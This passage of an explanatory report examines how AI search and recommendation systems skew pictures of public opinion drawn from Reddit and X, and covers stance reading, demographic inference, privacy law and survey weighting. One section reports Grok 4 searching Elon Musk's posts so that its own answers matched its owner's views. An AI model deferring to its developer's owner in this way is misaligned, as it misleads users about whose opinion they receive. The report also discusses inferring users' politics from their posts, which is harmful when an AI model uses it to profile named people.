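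Timing alone can produce large differences in votes. Suppose two equally good comments appear under a post, one immediately and one six hours later. Over twelve hours, 120 voters arrive at a steady rate, and each upvotes one of the available comments at random. The early comment gets all 60 votes from the first six hours and half of the next 60, so it ends with 90 votes and the later comment ends with 30.

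*Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (2024) ran a simulation of this kind for Reddit threads on mental health and compared it with the real votes. The first 30% of comments received more votes than their extra time on display would explain.

Posts probably get some votes because they appear high on the page, and some because people upvote what already has upvotes. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (2019) calls the first effect "position bias" and the second "social influence bias". The two are hard to separate because votes determine the order of the page. Authors with high reputations may also get votes because of who they are.

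Experiments confirm that early votes matter. In *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015), researchers gave randomly chosen Reddit posts a single upvote, and those posts ended up with higher scores on average. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) attributes most of the effect on posts to visibility, because the extra vote moved a post up the list and most people who vote on Reddit vote up. The 2015 paper also estimated that only 0.25% of daily visitors voted on what they viewed, although its data did not measure this directly. Both experiments are about a decade old, and Reddit has changed its ranking since, but a score still reflects the choices of people who saw the comment and voted.

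Votes can also make a majority look unanimous. Suppose 100 members of a subreddit vote on every comment about a policy that 70 of them support and 30 oppose. If they vote according to whether they agree, each supportive comment scores 70 − 30 = 40 and each opposing comment scores 30 − 70 = −40. Every supportive comment then ranks above every opposing one when sorted by score. If there are at least 20 supportive comments, an assistant that reads only the top 20 will find no opposition. Real voting is less extreme, since Reddit discourages downvoting just because of disagreement and many members vote for jokes or useful information.

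### What Reddit Answers takes from a thread

Reddit Answers, the site's own AI search, makes a further selection. In the audit introduced earlier, Goyal and colleagues took 10,000 real posts from 20 subreddits on money, health, law, relationships and similar topics, and used a language model to shorten each into a search query. They submitted each query three times, about five hours apart, which produced 30,000 answers. They then downloaded every thread the engine listed as a source. These threads contained 14.68 million comments, including those the engine had not selected.

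Comparing comments within the same thread prevented differences between topics and communities from affecting the results. The engine was much more likely to select prominent comments. The median selected comment outscored about 91% of its thread, compared with 45% for the median comment left out. The median time since the original post was 1.2 hours for selected comments and 5.9 hours for those left out. About 92% of selected comments replied directly to the post, compared with 53% of all comments.

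The engine rarely selected unpopular comments. Those with a score of zero or below made up 5.1% of all comments but 0.53% of the selected ones. Selected comments were also about a sixth as likely to carry Reddit's "controversial" label. If members downvote opinions they dislike, the engine will usually omit those opinions.

Writing style also affected which comments the engine selected. A comment's odds of selection rose by 49% for each standard deviation of formality and fell by 21% for each standard deviation of "experiential voice", the paper's measure of personal accounts that use words such as "I" and the past tense. Votes and position in the thread explained only 37% of the effect of experiential voice. The engine then rewrote much of the personal language in the comments it did select. Words such as "I", "me" and "my" made up 3.3% of the words in the quoted comments but 0.06% of those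 in the answers. A reader may therefore be unable to tell whether advice came from one person's bad experience or from fifty people.

Goyal and colleagues could not manipulate votes or wording, so they cannot show that a high score causes selection; the engine may simply have been choosing the best answers. They repeated the analysis using only direct replies to the post, and tested how strong an unmeasured influence would have to be to explain the results. The findings on visibility, formality and personal experience held up.

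Favouring well-received comments is also sensible for a question about repairing a laptop. The audit covered requests for advice and support, not questions about what people think of a law or a candidate. If the engine favours well-received comments for those opinion questions too, it will overstate how much people agree.

It also drew on about seven communities for a typical answer, and fewer than a fifth of the retrieved posts came from the subreddit where the question originated. For questions from the smaller subreddits, about two-thirds of the posts came from larger ones. An answer about what British mental-health patients think could therefore rely heavily on a larger international forum whose members use a different health system.

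Asking the same question again often produced different sources. For the ten larger subreddits, 41.8% of pairs of runs retrieved exactly the same posts, compared with 24.6% for the ten smaller ones. When the sources differed, they usually differed a lot. Among such pairs from the larger subreddits, the median overlap was 0.26, measured as the number of shared posts divided by the number of distinct posts across both runs. Two runs that each retrieved ten posts and had four in common would score 4 ÷ 16 = 0.25.

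Most of this variation came from retrieval. For the larger subreddits, two runs that found identical sources produced nearly identical text 89.6% of the time, while runs that found different sources did so once in 8,657 pairs. Answers based on different sources still had much in common, so a reader who asks a question twice may not notice that the sources have changed.

Repeating a search is an easy way to find out how much of an answer is due to chance. If 70% of the comments in one run favour a policy and 45% do in the next, neither figure is worth reporting alone. Agreement between runs is only limited evidence that a figure is representative, because every run favours the same kinds of comment. Repeating the search will bring in more posts, but it will not recover opinions that users have downvoted out of the results.

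### Which authors the models favour

The Reddit audit covered authors' standing on the site and the age of their accounts, but not their demographic traits. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) covers those traits for X, using 10,000 posts by 1,000 people who had given their age, sex, race, politics and other details in a survey. Three models, GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, repeatedly chose 10 posts from sets of 100. The researchers varied the instructions and the information supplied with each post.

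Given only the text, the models more often chose longer, more negative and more opinionated posts, especially about news and social problems. This changed whose posts they chose. The figures below compare each group's share of the chosen posts with its share of the rejected ones, averaged across the models.

| Authors | Difference in share |
|---|---|
| Aged 65 and over | +3.5 points |
| Aged 25–34 | −2.7 points |
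| Left-leaning | +3.8 points |
| Centrist | −4.9 points |
| Centre-right | −2.4 points |
| Right-leaning | +2.6 points |

The models could produce the age difference without information about authors' ages. News and social concerns were the subject of 48.7% of posts by authors aged 65 and over, but 15.3% of posts by those aged 18–24. A model that selects these posts more often will select more older authors. However, controlling for the measured features of the posts reduced the typical demographic difference by only about a third.

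Showing the models the numbers of likes, reposts and followers generally widened the existing differences. Posts chosen from text alone averaged 2.8 likes, and those chosen with the extra information averaged 7.8. Their authors' average following rose from about 57,000 to 116,000, compared with 6,300 for those whose posts the models passed over in the text-only test. A few very large accounts pull these averages up. Adding the authors' demographic details made little further difference.

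An assistant's developer could therefore hide like and follower counts from the model. This would remove one source of skew, but the text-only results show that models favour large accounts even without them. Hiding the counts could also worsen the age skew, because older authors lost part of their advantage when the models were given engagement counts.

The instructions had a large effect. When the researchers asked for "controversial" posts, men and older authors each gained 11.5 points. When they asked for "popular" posts, the sex difference nearly disappeared and the age difference slightly reversed. An assistant looking for posts about a political row is doing something similar to finding "controversial" posts. *Polarization by Default* (2026), an earlier study by four of the same researchers, had a similar result. Across 540,000 recommendations on three platforms, polarised content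 was the strongest predictor of selection, even when the prompt didn't mention engagement.

On X, a preference for older authors would partly offset the shortage of older users. That offset would be accidental, and a developer could not rely on it to persist with a new prompt or model. Newer models have replaced all three that Pagan and colleagues tested. The study's sample was also older and more centrist than X's users, and the models ranked fixed sets of posts instead of searching for them. The size of each difference is therefore specific to the experiment, and an assistant should not use these figures as correction factors.

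### Grok and Elon Musk's posts

In July 2025, Grok 4 briefly gave one account more weight than all the others. Soon after the model's release, users noticed that it sometimes looked up the opinion of Elon Musk, who owned xAI, before giving its own. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) reproduced the behaviour on the first attempt by asking Grok to say in one word which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched the web for Musk's stance, then searched X for "from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Gaza OR Hamas)". The searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts, and Grok answered "Israel".

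The result varied by chance and with the wording of the question. Another user who asked the same question saw Grok search for its own earlier statements and then answer "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom Grok supported, Grok ran three web searches and two searches of X and wrote a long comparison of both sides.

The standing instructions that Willison obtained from Grok told it to search for sources representing all parties when a question was controversial. They did not tell it to consult Musk. Willison's best guess was that Grok looked for Musk's opinion because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. xAI gave much the same explanation on July 15, saying that when the model was asked for its opinion, its reasoning started from the premise that an AI has none, and it then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that its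 answer would match the company's views.

xAI changed the instructions, and Willison (2025) quotes the new lines. Grok's answers now had to come from its own analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. For questions about its own identity or preferences, a second instruction told it to distrust what others had written about it on the web and X, and to avoid searching there.

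The episode concerned questions about Grok's own opinion, so it does not show that Grok searched for Musk's posts when users asked what the public thought. The new instructions do not cover questions about public opinion either. An ordinary search of X could still return 19 posts by one prolific author, and the assistant would have to recognize them as one person's view. The earlier instruction to represent all parties did not prevent the search for Musk's posts, so a developer also needs to check which accounts the model actually searches.

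### Retrieving a fair spread of opinion

A more ambitious remedy is to redesign the search so that it returns a fair spread of opinions. Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*, argue that existing systems treat disagreement as an error to resolve. That works for a question about what the corporate tax rate is, but not for one about what small businesses think of it. Standard methods for making results more varied don't solve this problem, because they remove documents that resemble each other, and two people who disagree about a fee may use nearly the same words.

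Researchers at Amazon built a system called Opinion-Aware RAG, or O-RAG. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved text. Before anyone asks a question, a language model splits each stored document into separate entries for the things it discusses. A hotel review might yield one entry about the pool and another about breakfast. The model labels each entry with its sentiment, the strength of that sentiment and whatever is known about the author. The system then searches both the labels and the text.

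To judge the results, Agrawal and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much work it would take to turn one distribution into another. Imagine each distribution as piles of sand along a line from very negative to very positive. The distance is the smallest total of sand moved multiplied by how far it travels. In symbols, for retrieved opinions *R* and population opinions *P*:

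*W*ₚ(*R*, *P*) = ( inf ∫ |*x* − *y*|ᵖ dγ(*x*, *y*) )^(1/*p*)

Here γ is a plan for moving material from positions *x* in *R* to positions *y* in *P*. The integral adds up the movement in a plan, and "inf" selects the plan with the smallest total. The number *p* sets how heavily long moves count. The experiments used *p* = 1, so each move counts as the share moved times the distance.

Suppose half of the stored posts score −20 for sentiment and half score +20, and a search returns 16 negative posts and 4 positive ones. To match the stored posts, 6 of the 20 results would have to move 40 points, so the distance is 0.3 × 40 = 12. If the search returned 10 of each, the distance would be 0.

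Agrawal and colleagues compared O-RAG with an ordinary search of the same documents, retrieving 20 each time. The documents came from forums for online sellers and from reviews of three hotels.

| Documents | Distance, ordinary search | Distance, O-RAG | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller forums | 8.87 | 7.24 | 18% |
| Silverton, Las Vegas | 15.31 | 9.17 | 40% |
| Ambassador, Bangkok | 19.15 | 14.54 | 24% |
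| Ala Moana, Honolulu | 12.88 | 6.75 | 48% |

The retrieved opinions were 18% to 48% closer to those in the stored documents. In a blind comparison of 48 pairs of answers about the forums, annotators preferred O-RAG's 79.2% of the time. The gains may be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers chose subjects on which people disagreed. The forum result was statistically significant with 10, 40 and 60 documents, but seems not to have been with 20. Some of the benefit came from splitting the documents. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 prepared them, splitting alone gave a wider range of sentiment than splitting plus labels.

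O-RAG found fewer kinds of author than ordinary search. On the seller forums, the share of business-size categories that appeared in the results fell from 78.3% to 68.1%, a relative drop of 13.0%. For categories of selling experience, the drop was 6.9%. Ordinary search found a wider range of sellers partly because it returned many documents that were off the subject. Among documents that did mention the subject, O-RAG increased coverage by 9.6% for business size and 31.6% for experience.

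A larger difficulty is that the formula refers to the opinions of a population, but Agrawal and colleagues estimate these from the stored documents, which they acknowledge may be a biased sample. This may be acceptable for hotel reviews if the question is what reviewers thought, but for public opinion on X, it means treating the heaviest posters' output as what the public thinks.

In the earlier example of 100 accounts, a search that matched the stored posts perfectly would report 72% in favour, and its distance from those posts would be zero. Among the account holders, 44% are in favour. With opponents scored as 0 and supporters as 1, the search's distance from the account holders' opinions would be 0.72 − 0.44 = 0.28. Improving the search could not reduce that distance, because its target is the share of posts in favour, while the question is about the share of people.

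## From posts to people: sampling accounts, reading stance and inferring traits

A search returns posts, but a pollster's methods require one record for each person, with their stance and a few of their traits. To build these records, an assistant has to word the query, group the posts by author, read each author's stance, and estimate traits such as age and sex.

### Wording the query

Suppose a developer wants to be fair to both sides in the dispute about closing the main street, so the assistant searches for 20 posts with the supporters' slogan and 20 with the opponents'. The sample will split evenly whatever residents think, because the developer fixed the proportions in advance. The assistant could instead run a single search for posts with either slogan and take 40 at random. If 900 accounts had each posted the supporters' slogan once and 300 had each posted the opponents' once, that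 sample would contain about 30 supporters and 10 opponents.

Statisticians call the first design selection on the dependent variable, because it chooses people by what it is supposed to measure. Cerina (2025) describes a procedure for polling X users with a language model in *PoSSUM*, and warns that searching for each candidate separately exaggerates support for the smaller parties. PoSSUM therefore names all the candidates in one query. Cerina and Duch (2023), in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, had earlier collected tweets containing either "Biden" or "Trump". Separate searches still make sense when the user wants to read the best arguments on each side and doesn't need numbers.

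A joint query can also favor one side. *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)* (Khare, Shin and Singhal, 2026) used 39 queries to find posts about six crises. The queries include "Operation Sindoor", India's name for its strikes in May 2025, but not "Bunyan Marsoos", Pakistan's name for its response. This probably did little harm, since the neutral query "India Pakistan" matched 17,436 posts and "Operation Sindoor" only 396. A one-sided query matters more when an assistant runs only two searches. The assistant should search for the street's name with "cars" or "traffic", and avoid relying on "car ban" or "pedestrian zone" alone.

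Even a neutral query finds only people who care enough to post about the subject. To reach others, PoSSUM also searches for randomly chosen trending topics. If the political query is limited to 500 posts and there are ten topics, each topic gets 50, so half the posts come from the political query and half from the trending topics. Cerina calls this split arbitrary and says it needs tuning.

The model then reads these people's other posts for signs of their politics. This could plausibly work for a presidential election, since many people eventually mention it. Someone found through a football match has probably never written about the main street. The assistant should record "no view found" for them, because a guess based on their general politics would be a prediction rather than an opinion they have expressed.

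### One record for each account

Grouping the 44 posts in the street example by author gives 30 records. A resident who posted six times against the closure counts as one opponent. If an author's posts conflict, the most recent is usually the best guide to their current view, though "mixed" is more accurate for someone who is clearly torn. A person with two accounts will still count twice, and the assistant will rarely be able to tell.

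Some accounts belong to shops, newspapers or campaign groups, and their names and descriptions usually make this clear. Others belong to people outside the target population. X shows the country where each account is based, according to TechyGeeksHome's *How to Block or Hide X (Twitter) Accounts by Country* (2026), but an assistant could use this information only if its search tool returned it.

A country label also can't separate a city's residents from everyone else in the country. For that, the assistant needs the location that users type into their profiles. Cerina and Duch had a model convert these entries into American states, though some people had written only "USA". They used a separate prompt because the entries are fairly reliable and they did not want to mix them with guesses about other traits. On Reddit, the community is only a weak hint of location. Khare and colleagues call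 r/india an India-aligned community but make no assumption about its posters' nationality.

Bots are harder to remove. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang and Lin, 2026) cites research that estimated that 9% to 15% of active Twitter accounts showed bot-like behaviour. It also reports that accounts run by language models make existing detectors noticeably less accurate.

An account's history is still the best signal for detecting bots, and it takes considerable effort to fake. Katyal (2026), in *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection*, tested two classifiers on 2,432 hand-checked Twitter accounts, 43% of them bots. The one given only details such as account age, follower numbers and the form of the username was right 92% of the time, compared with 77% for the one given features of the profile text and a single post. Katyal then rewrote the bots' posts to look more human, with fewer links and hashtags.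 This made the text classifier less accurate but had essentially no effect on the history classifier. In a harsher test, which altered the measured text features directly, the text classifier did worse than chance.

These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The accounts are old, from a time when a verified badge was a strong sign of a human, but X now sells verification. Operators can also buy aged accounts or wait for new ones to age. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) adds that drawing benchmark accounts at random inflates measured performance, and that detectors often fail on later bots.

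Bots are also less common on X than in Katyal's collection. His classifier found 89% of the bots, and his results imply that it wrongly flagged about 5% of the humans. Among 1,000 accounts that include 100 bots, it would remove 89 bots and 45 people, so a third of the removed accounts would be human. Many of these people would be newcomers with few followers, because the classifier associates those features with bots. Researchers could sensibly calculate the result with and without the flagged accounts, and if the two figures are close, bots are not the main problem.

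AI-written text is a poor reason for removing an account, since a resident may use a chatbot to polish a real complaint. Coordination is a better reason, and *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* lists bursts of simultaneous activity and unusually dense networks of accounts among its signs. An assistant may notice five near-identical posts within a minute, but it can't see much of a network in 44 posts, so the platform is far better placed to detect coordination.

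### Reading stance instead of mood

Many tools for analysing social media measure sentiment, the mood of the words, instead of stance.

| Invented post about closing the main street | Mood | Stance |
|---|---|---|
| "Furious. Another child nearly hit outside the bakery. Get the cars out!" | Negative | For |
| "Sure, keep the traffic. Who needs lungs?" | Sarcastic | For |
| "I love our main street exactly as it is." | Positive | Against |
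| "The council votes on the closure on Tuesday." | Neutral | None |

A sentiment count would class the first author as an opponent and the third as a supporter. To avoid this, the assistant has to tell the model exactly what the stance is about. Khare and colleagues recorded stance towards India and stance towards Pakistan separately, because a comment can criticise both. They also required coders to judge sarcasm by its intended meaning.

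Rules for labelling stance can distort a count. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about data centres, labelled posts that reported the rejection of a data centre as "against". But someone who shares such news may be pleased, dismayed or just passing it on. If opponents have had a run of victories, this rule will count the resulting news posts as public opposition.

Recent models read stance correctly about three-quarters of the time. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on labelling stance as "favor", "against" or "neutral". On 3,006 English texts, GPT-5.6 was right 78.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 74.8%. On 2,584 Chinese conversations, where the stance of a reply may depend on what came before it, the figures were 74.7% and 72.5%. The models answered with little or no reasoning, and newer ones may do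 better.

In the Chinese conversations, GPT-5.6 made about 655 mistakes. Only 35 of them confused support with opposition, and the rest involved the neutral label. A count of supporters against opponents may therefore be more reliable than an estimate of how many people have no view.

Models misread the stance of indirect posts more often. Niu and Zhang (2026), in *SICI*, scored tweets by how much a reader has to infer, taking account of irony, missing context and whether the tweet names its subject. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, was right on about 86% of fairly direct tweets and 38% of the most indirect ones, where it mostly answered that there was no stance. GPT-4o followed the same pattern. They tried 15 remedies on the hardest tweets, including extra background information and debates between copies of the model. These mostly replaced one error with another, so the model either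 missed real stances or reported ones that weren't there.

Combining several model calls can still help on other material. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Adaptive Worker Allocation for Stance Detection* (2026), a method of this kind raised Gemini's score on posts about COVID-19 from 82 to 86 out of 100. Most of the gain came from posts about keeping schools closed, where the score rose from 76 to 87.

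Such errors do not cancel out if one side is more ironic than the other. Suppose 50 residents support the closure in plain words and 50 oppose it with jokes. If the model recognises 86% of the supporters and 38% of the opponents and calls everyone else neutral, it will report 43 supporters and 19 opponents. Support among people with a view will appear to be 69% instead of 50%.

People disagree about stance too. Researchers often measure agreement with a number called kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

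κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders agree on 70% of posts and would agree on 40% by chance, κ is 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5. The two human coders in the Reddit study reached 0.52 for stance towards India and 0.56 for stance towards Pakistan. GPT-5.2's agreement with the final labels was higher, at 0.66 and 0.78, but the comparison favours GPT-5.2 because it and two other models had voted on the labels the humans disputed. Some posts have no single correct reading, so an assistant should allow "unclear" as an answer.

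### Guessing age, sex and politics

The last part of the record is the author's traits, which few people state but programs have guessed for years. In 2019, Zijian Wang, Scott Hale and colleagues published a well-known classifier that used an account's profile picture, username, display name and short description to estimate sex, age group and whether the account belonged to an organisation. Its oldest age group was 40 and over, so it could not pick out pensioners.

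Language models can also read the posts. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, gave models only X usernames and let them look up the rest. Their main test used 1,384 accounts whose owners had taken part in a 2018 survey, so the researchers could compare each guess with the person's own answers. Most of the owners were in Britain, the United States and other Western countries.

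| Trait | Possible answers | GPT-4o correct | o3 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 13–18, 19–24, 25–64, 65 and over | 72% | 90% |
| Sex | Female, male | 78% | 79% |
| Social class | Low, middle, high | 88% | 65% |
| Politics | Liberal, moderate, conservative | 59% | 42% |

The 90% score for age is less impressive than it looks, because the median participant in the original survey was 33 and a program that always answered "25–64" would probably have scored well too. The "middle" class likewise covers everyone from lower middle to upper middle. These categories are too broad for correcting a sample, where the difference between ages 30 and 60 may matter most.

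The share of accounts for which o3 identified social class correctly also ranged from 18% to 65%, depending on the prompt and on whether the model received a username or a link. GPT-4o was significantly worse at recognising the politics of conservatives than of liberals or moderates. That error would make a sample appear to have too few conservatives even when it did not.

GPT-4o and o3 were both worse at judging the age of accounts with little activity. Alizadeh and colleagues created 48 fictional accounts and filled each with 30 posts that GPT-4o wrote to suit an invented person. X suspended 21 of them. On the other 27, GPT-4o got the age group right 45% of the time and o3 31%, although both identified the sex correctly 93% of the time. The models also answered fairly confidently about the suspended accounts, for which they could see only a name and a picture. Their accuracy on sex and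 politics was about the same for these accounts, which suggests that they had relied on names and faces for the active accounts too. With so few accounts, the experiment provides only tentative evidence of how the models work.

An assistant can reduce such guessing by requiring a minimum number of posts. Cerina and Duch gave the model ten recent tweets per person in one sample, and accepted people with five in another. At xAI's price of $5 per thousand posts, fetching ten posts for each of 30 residents would cost $1.50. But a minimum removes the people who post least, who are already under-represented, so it is better to keep them and mark their traits as unknown. PoSSUM's prompt instead requires the model to give an answer for every trait, though it also requires the model to indicate how speculative each answer is.

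Some traits are too hard to infer from an account. Cerina and Duch compared labels from an older model, GPT-3.5, with those from paid human raters who saw the same accounts. Only sex, state and voting intention came close to a common minimum standard of agreement. Agreement on household income was not statistically different from chance. Education also fell below the standard, which is a problem because education strongly affects who uses Reddit.

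Correcting a sample by past vote can also be partly circular. A model may infer that someone voted Republican from their opposition to a carbon tax. If the question is what people think of the tax, the inferred vote already depends on the answer. The assistant should infer traits from posts on other subjects where it can. One inferred trait can also influence the next, so a model that has just written "highly educated" may be more likely to write "Democrat". Cerina and Duch shuffled the order of the traits for each person so that this would not push the whole sample in one direction.

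### Why small errors matter, and how to correct them

A model that is right 95% of the time can still be wrong about nearly half of the accounts it assigns to a small group. Suppose five of 100 accounts belong to people over 55, and the model recognises all five but also labels 5% of the other 95 as over 55. That adds 4.75 accounts on average, so 49% of the 9.75 accounts labelled "over 55" are mislabelled.

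The group's apparent opinion then moves towards everyone else's. If 80% of the older people oppose a proposal and 40% of the younger ones do, opposition in the mixed group will be about 61%. Giving this group more weight, as a pollster would, also gives more weight to the younger people in it.

A misclassification table can repair much of this. The researcher takes accounts whose owners' ages are known, perhaps from a survey, and compares the known ages with the model's labels. Suppose the model labels 90% of people over 55 correctly and mislabels 5% of the rest. In a sample of 2,000 accounts with 100 older people, it would produce these numbers:

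| | Labelled over 55 | Labelled 55 or under | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really over 55 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Really 55 or under | 95 | 1,805 | 1,900 |
| Total | 185 | 1,815 | 2,000 |

In practice the researcher sees only the bottom row. Let *N* be the number of accounts, *L* the number labelled over 55, *s* the share of older people labelled correctly and *f* the share of younger people mislabelled. The true number of older people is then

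(*L* − *f* × *N*) ÷ (*s* − *f*) = (185 − 0.05 × 2,000) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 100

The same formula recovers the opinions of people over 55. With the percentages above, 840 of the 2,000 people oppose the proposal, and the model labels 110 of these opponents as over 55. Applying the formula to all the opponents gives (110 − 0.05 × 840) ÷ 0.85 = 80 older opponents. The sample has 100 older people, so the estimate matches the true 80% opposition, compared with 59% among those the model labels as over 55.

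This correction assumes that the model makes the same errors on opponents as on supporters, and that the error rates hold for the new sample. Small mistakes in those rates matter. If the researcher believes that *f* is 4% when it is really 5%, the formula gives 122 older people instead of 100. The correction also needs a large sample. With 44 accounts, two of them labelled over 55, the formula gives a negative number of older people, (2 − 2.2) ÷ 0.85. An assistant working from a few dozen posts can use the table to see how unreliable its labels are, but its sample is too small to correct them.

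Cerina and Duch published a table of this kind for voting intention. Of the 2,197 people whom human raters labelled Biden voters, the model gave 1,906 the same label, but labelled 50 as Trump voters and 234 as non-voters. The human labels are also guesses, so the table measures how often the model and the human raters disagree, not how often either is wrong.

### Privacy

Someone who complains about traffic under their own name has not agreed to have a program work out their politics and ethnicity. The purpose may be harmless, since the answer gives only totals, but the process creates a list of named accounts with guessed political views, which a government could use to find its critics or a campaign could use to target voters.

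European law treats such a list as sensitive. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Alizadeh and colleagues note that it sets strict requirements on transparency, consent and keeping data to a minimum, and gives people a right to object. Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveal political opinions, ethnic origin or religious beliefs unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or the person having clearly made the information public. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this protection extends to data that reveal such facts only indirectly. The exception for public information arguably applies when a person posts "I voted Green", but it does not apply when a model infers their vote from their taste in cars.

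X's developer rules similarly forbid inferring an individual user's politics, ethnicity, religion or health, but allow aggregate analysis that stores no personal data. Age group and region are less sensitive, so an assistant that infers only these avoids the most sensitive inferences, but its correction is weaker.

Some models refuse to infer people's traits. Cerina kept using a version of GPT-4o from May 2024 throughout the American election campaign because later versions refused too often. But Alizadeh and colleagues report that GPT-4o and o3 never refused, and recommend that companies block such inference in public products while keeping it available for approved research. If a model refuses more often for people who write about religion or illness, those people will be underrepresented in the sample.

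A program can learn to infer traits without a list of people whose traits are known. Ardehaly and Culotta (2017), in *Mining the Demographics of Political Sentiment from Twitter*, used a technique called learning from label proportions. They collected 88 million tweets with location tags in the year before the 2016 American election and sorted them into 424 groups, mostly single counties. They did not know who had written any tweet, but census data gave the share of each county's people who were graduates, for example. The program learned which words were more common where graduates were more common, and the researchers could retrain it every day as the language changed.

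For political views, the program had to match figures for whole states. It predicted a share *h* for each county, then averaged the counties according to *w*, their numbers of tweets:

state share = Σ(*w* × *h*) ÷ Σ*w*

Training adjusted each word's weight until these averages came close to the known state figures. The method's estimates of support for Clinton and Trump by demographic group had errors 28% to 44% smaller than those of simpler methods, when measured against polls with the same breakdown.

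The program still made inferences by scoring individual tweets, but nobody had to keep a profile of any author. However, a pattern among places may not hold among people. For example, words that are common in counties with many graduates may come from the non-graduates who live there. The program was also trained on political statistics based largely on polls, which do not exist for most questions people ask an assistant. And it needs millions of posts with known locations, so a platform or a research group would have to run it in advance. An assistant could then look up the totals, but it could not produce them from 44 posts.

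## Weighting the sample to match the population

Once an assistant has one record for each person, it can correct the sample as a pollster would. For example, it might have forty accounts that have posted about a proposal, sorted into three age groups.

| Age | Accounts | In favour | Share of sample | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 28 | 21 (75%) | 70% | 30% |
| 35–54 | 10 | 5 (50%) | 25% | 33% |
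| 55 and over | 2 | 0 (0%) | 5% | 37% |

Of the forty accounts, 26 (65%) favour the proposal. But the younger accounts are much keener on it than the older ones, and young people's share of the sample is more than twice their share of the population.

### Post-stratification

Post-stratification averages the groups' opinions by their shares of the population instead of their shares of the sample. If *P* is a group's share of the population and *y* is the percentage of the group in favour, the estimate is

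Σ(*P* × *y*) = 0.30 × 75 + 0.33 × 50 + 0.37 × 0 = 39%

Weighting each person, as in the main-street example, gives the same result:

- 18–34: 0.30 ÷ 0.70 = 0.43
- 35–54: 0.33 ÷ 0.25 = 1.32
- 55 and over: 0.37 ÷ 0.05 = 7.4

Weights are convenient because the assistant can use the same forty to estimate how many people support the proposal, how many worry about its cost and how many have changed their minds.

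The method needs the size of every group in the population and a reasonable number of people from every group in the sample. It is the best choice when both are available, because it is simple and requires few assumptions. Here the sample has only two older people, which is too few. If one of them had been in favour, that group's support would be 50% and the estimate would be 57.5%, so the majority depends on a single account. If one younger person changed their stance, the estimate would move by only about 1 point.

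### Effective sample size

Unequal weights make an estimate less precise. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen people who would give an estimate of the same accuracy. If *w* is each person's weight,

effective sample size = (Σ*w*)² ÷ Σ*w*²

The forty weights add up to 40, and their squares add up to 132.1, of which the two older people contribute 109.5. The effective sample size is therefore 40² ÷ 132.1, or about 12, compared with 40 if the weights were equal.

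The standard margin of error for a percentage near 50% is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ *n*). For 40 people it is about 15 points either way, and for 12 it is about 28. The corrected result is thus 39%, give or take 28 points, or anywhere from 11% to 67%. This margin covers only chance and leaves out any bias that remains after weighting.

Survey software may report a much smaller margin, because it often works out the uncertainty separately for each group:

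1.96 × √Σ(*P*² × *y* × (1 − *y*) ÷ *n*)

Here *y* is a proportion and *n* is the number of accounts in the group. For the older group *y* is 0, so its term is also 0, as if agreement between two people proved that everyone over 55 agreed. The resulting margin is 11 points, but it would be 28 if one of the two were in favour. An assistant that runs standard code and copies the result could easily publish the 11-point margin.

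### Limiting the largest weights

Pollsters often cap their weights, a practice called trimming. With a cap of 3, the two older people get a weight of 3 each instead of 7.4. The estimate rises to 50%, the effective sample size doubles to 24, and the margin of error falls to 20 points. But some of the original bias returns, because people over 55 now make up 19% of the weighted sample when they should make up 37%.

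Raising the cap from 1.32 to 7.4 lowers the estimate from 56% to 39%, so the developer should choose the cap before anyone sees the results.

Merging small groups with their neighbours also limits the weights. Treating everyone aged 35 and over as one group of 12 people, 5 of them in favour, gives an estimate of 52%. This assumes the two merged age groups hold similar opinions, but the limited evidence in the sample suggests they don't.

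Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues (2019), in *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media*, tested a gentler method called informed smoothing. It adds *k* imaginary people to the sample, divided among the groups in the same proportions as the population, before calculating the weights:

smoothed sample share = (people in group + *k* × *P*) ÷ (sample size + *k*)

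With *k* = 10, the older group's smoothed share is (2 + 3.7) ÷ 50 = 11.4%, so its weight is 0.37 ÷ 0.114 = 3.2. As *k* increases, every weight moves towards 1, where there is no correction. The imaginary people have no opinions, so they affect only the weights.

| Treatment | Support if neither older person is in favour | Support if one is | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 65.0% | 67.5% | 40 |
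| Full weights | 39.0% | 57.5% | 12 |
| Weights capped at 3 | 50.0% | 59.6% | 24 |
| Two older groups merged | 51.7% | 57.5% | 23 |
| Smoothed, *k* = 10 | 50.4% | 60.4% | 24 |

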